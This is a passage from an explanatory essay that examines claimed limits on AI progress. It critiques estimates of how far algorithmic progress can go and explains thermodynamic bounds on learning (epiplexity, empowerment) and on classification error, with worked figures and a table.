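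The same paper also relates its scores to the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. Ten times as much compute makes the tasks 4.2 times longer, and 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute makes them about 11,000 times longer. Both results extrapolate far beyond the data. They describe the same improvement, which looks modest as a score but enormous as a task length, and thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer either scale.

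### Where the 12 orders for software come from

Nobody knows how far algorithmic progress can go. Davidson and colleagues reach their 12 orders of magnitude by comparing AI training with human learning:

1. They take the computation in a human lifetime of learning to be 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. They assume that training GPT-6, which was then a future model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP. This extrapolates the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
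3. If each of GPT-6's FLOP were as useful as one of the brain's, matching human efficiency would save a factor of 10⁵.
4. They add 4 to 10 orders for improvements beyond the brain, which gives 9 to 15. The midpoint is 12.

The fourth step rests on a separate estimate by Davidson and a co-author. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of the data they learn from is poor. Brains are also limited by biological constraints and evolved through a blind search. These are reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't determine its size.

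The first step depends on an equally uncertain figure. Thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the rate Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, is about 10²⁴ FLOP. His wider range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ would give 10²² to 10²⁶, so the saving in the third step could be 3 to 7 orders of magnitude. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began learning.

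Kaplan's figures suggest starting instead from a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only 2 orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ and would bring the total down to 6–12 orders. The final limit wouldn't necessarily be lower, because if a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can already do what Davidson and colleagues expected from one trained with 10²⁹, developers have achieved three of the 12 orders.

Davidson and colleagues describe all their estimates as distances to "effective physical limits". This is misleading for software, because that calculation doesn't use any physical law. Establishing a true limit would require proving that no algorithm could reach a given capability with fewer than a certain number of operations. Such proofs exist for some narrow problems, like sorting a list by comparing its items, but not for writing software or doing scientific research.

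### A thermodynamic bound on learning

Another approach is to skip FLOP and ask how much energy learning requires. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) defines epiplexity as the number of bits of information that a system's memory contains about its environment. Suppose a robot is in one of eight equally likely mazes. If it identifies which one, it has acquired 3 bits. A video of the walls might take billions of bits to store, but it would still provide only 3 bits about which maze it is.

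In their notation, Z is the unknown feature of the environment, and W is the system's internal state before and after learning. The information acquired is

ΔI = I(W after; Z | W before),

the information that the new state gives about Z beyond what the old state already gave. Dividing ΔI by the energy consumed gives learning efficiency in bits per joule.

Landauer's bound concerns heat, though, and a machine may consume energy without turning it all into heat. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore write

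energy consumed = heat released + change in internal energy + work done on the outside + energy stored for later.

A robot that uses 100 joules might use 20 to lift a box, store 10 in a spring and release 70 as heat. A bound on bits per joule of heat applies only to those 70 joules. For a data centre, the difference between energy used and heat released is negligible, since it does hardly any work on its surroundings and stores little energy.

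Starting from an earlier result on the thermodynamics of learning, they derive

heat released ≥ kT ln 2 × ΔI − T × ΔS,

where ΔS is the change in the entropy of the learner's memory. If the memory's entropy is the same at the end as at the start, ΔS is zero, and at 300 K the learner can acquire at most 3.5×10²⁰ bits per joule of heat. The proof assumes surroundings at a constant temperature, random changes that affect either the learner or the data but never both at once, and a learner that obtains its information about Z only through the data.

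Takahashi and Hayashi also prove that without the condition on memory, the heat can be arbitrarily close to zero. A machine with n blank bits can copy n random bits into them reversibly, just as Bennett's machine copies its answer. The two results agree because the copy raises the memory's entropy by n bits, so the two terms on the right of the inequality cancel. But copying uses up the blank memory, and to get more, the machine must erase something or bring in new memory that someone had to prepare. The limit of 3.5×10²⁰ bits per joule therefore applies to a learner that keeps reusing the same memory, when the energy for preparing that memory is counted.

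Even for such a learner, the minimum energy is tiny. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each can store at most 1.6×10¹² bits. Under the bound, acquiring that much information would release at least 4.6×10⁻⁹ joules, about 10²² times less than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses on H100s.

Epiplexity is also a poor measure of intelligence. Suppose Z is the rules of chess, and a program that already knows them becomes a champion by playing against itself. The program has learned no new bits about Z, because good play follows from the rules, but working out how to play well may take an immense amount of computation. Takahashi and Hayashi say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee achieving goals, and that their numbers depend on the chosen test. The bound also doesn't supply the constant σ_eff, the gain in capability per erased bit, that Anbar Jafari and colleagues needed for their limit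 on AI growth.

Nobody can specify Z for real language models, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how much better one model compresses text than another. They compare two small models from the Pythia family, which need 3.44 and 2.98 bits per token. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5×10⁸ bits. Its training took an estimated 4.4×10⁹ joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule.

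Comparing this figure with 3.5×10²⁰ does not show that training is 21 orders of magnitude from a physical limit, because bits saved in compressing a text are not bits stored in the model. The figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of a billion tokens. Testing on two billion would double it, and a long enough text would push it past the supposed limit without violating any physical law. Takahashi and Hayashi offer the number only as an example of reporting under stated conventions. They attribute the diminishing returns of larger training runs mainly to algorithms and engineering losses, not to thermodynamics.

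Their second measure, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that a system's actions could convey to its later observations. A robot that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment. The measure describes what the robot's body and surroundings make possible and, by design, leaves out how well its software chooses. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest kT ln 2 per bit as a plausible scale for the energy of control, but don't prove that it is a general minimum. A switch that turns on a lamp and one that starts a factory each provide one bit, so a limit on these bits wouldn't limit what a machine can accomplish with them.

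### A thermodynamic bound on classification

Hasegawa's finding that a classifier must create entropy to do better than guessing applies to a device that jumps at random among a set of states. Each input belongs to one of two classes, say cat or dog, and its class determines how often each jump occurs. The device always starts in the same state, and after a fixed time someone reads its state and guesses the class. A receptor on a living cell that distinguishes harmful molecules from harmless ones works roughly this way.

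If the two classes are equally likely and entropy builds up at a steady rate, his bound becomes

error ≥ ½ × [1 − sin √(S/2)],

where S is the entropy created in a run with a cat plus that in a run with a dog, in units of k. The formula applies up to S = π²/2, or about 4.9. The table also gives the corresponding heat at 300 K, assuming that all the entropy leaves the device as heat:

| Entropy created, both classes together | Heat (J) | Lowest error the bound allows |
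|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 k | 4.1×10⁻²² | 39% |
| 1 k | 4.1×10⁻²¹ | 18% |
| 2 k | 8.3×10⁻²¹ | 8% |
| 4 k | 1.7×10⁻²⁰ | 0.6% |
| 4.9 k or more | 2.0×10⁻²⁰ or more | 0% |

A single FP16 operation on an H100 uses 35 million times as much energy as the heat in the last row.

Hasegawa also derives bounds from the number of jumps. In one, the minimum error falls roughly exponentially as the device jumps more often, but never reaches zero. This minimum depends on the sum of the two classes' initial jump rates, multiplied by the running time. When that product is 10, the error must be at least about 10⁻⁵, and when it is 33, at least about 10⁻¹⁵. But the number of jumps doesn't measure energy, since a device can jump back and forth between two states of equal energy without releasing any heat on average.

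These bounds assume that the jump rates stay constant during a run. Tkachenko's spring network has a minimum heat of zero, but it doesn't contradict the bounds because its operator slowly changes the input, and therefore the forces, during the run. A designer can therefore avoid Hasegawa's entropy requirement by using a different kind of device.

The formulas also don't account for the difficulty of the question. The minimum entropy is the same for telling a cat from a dog as for telling a correct mathematical proof from a subtly flawed one, although the second may take vastly more computation. Establishing a maximum intelligence would require showing that some task is impossible for any device, however much energy it has, and Hasegawa's bounds don't rule out any task in this way.
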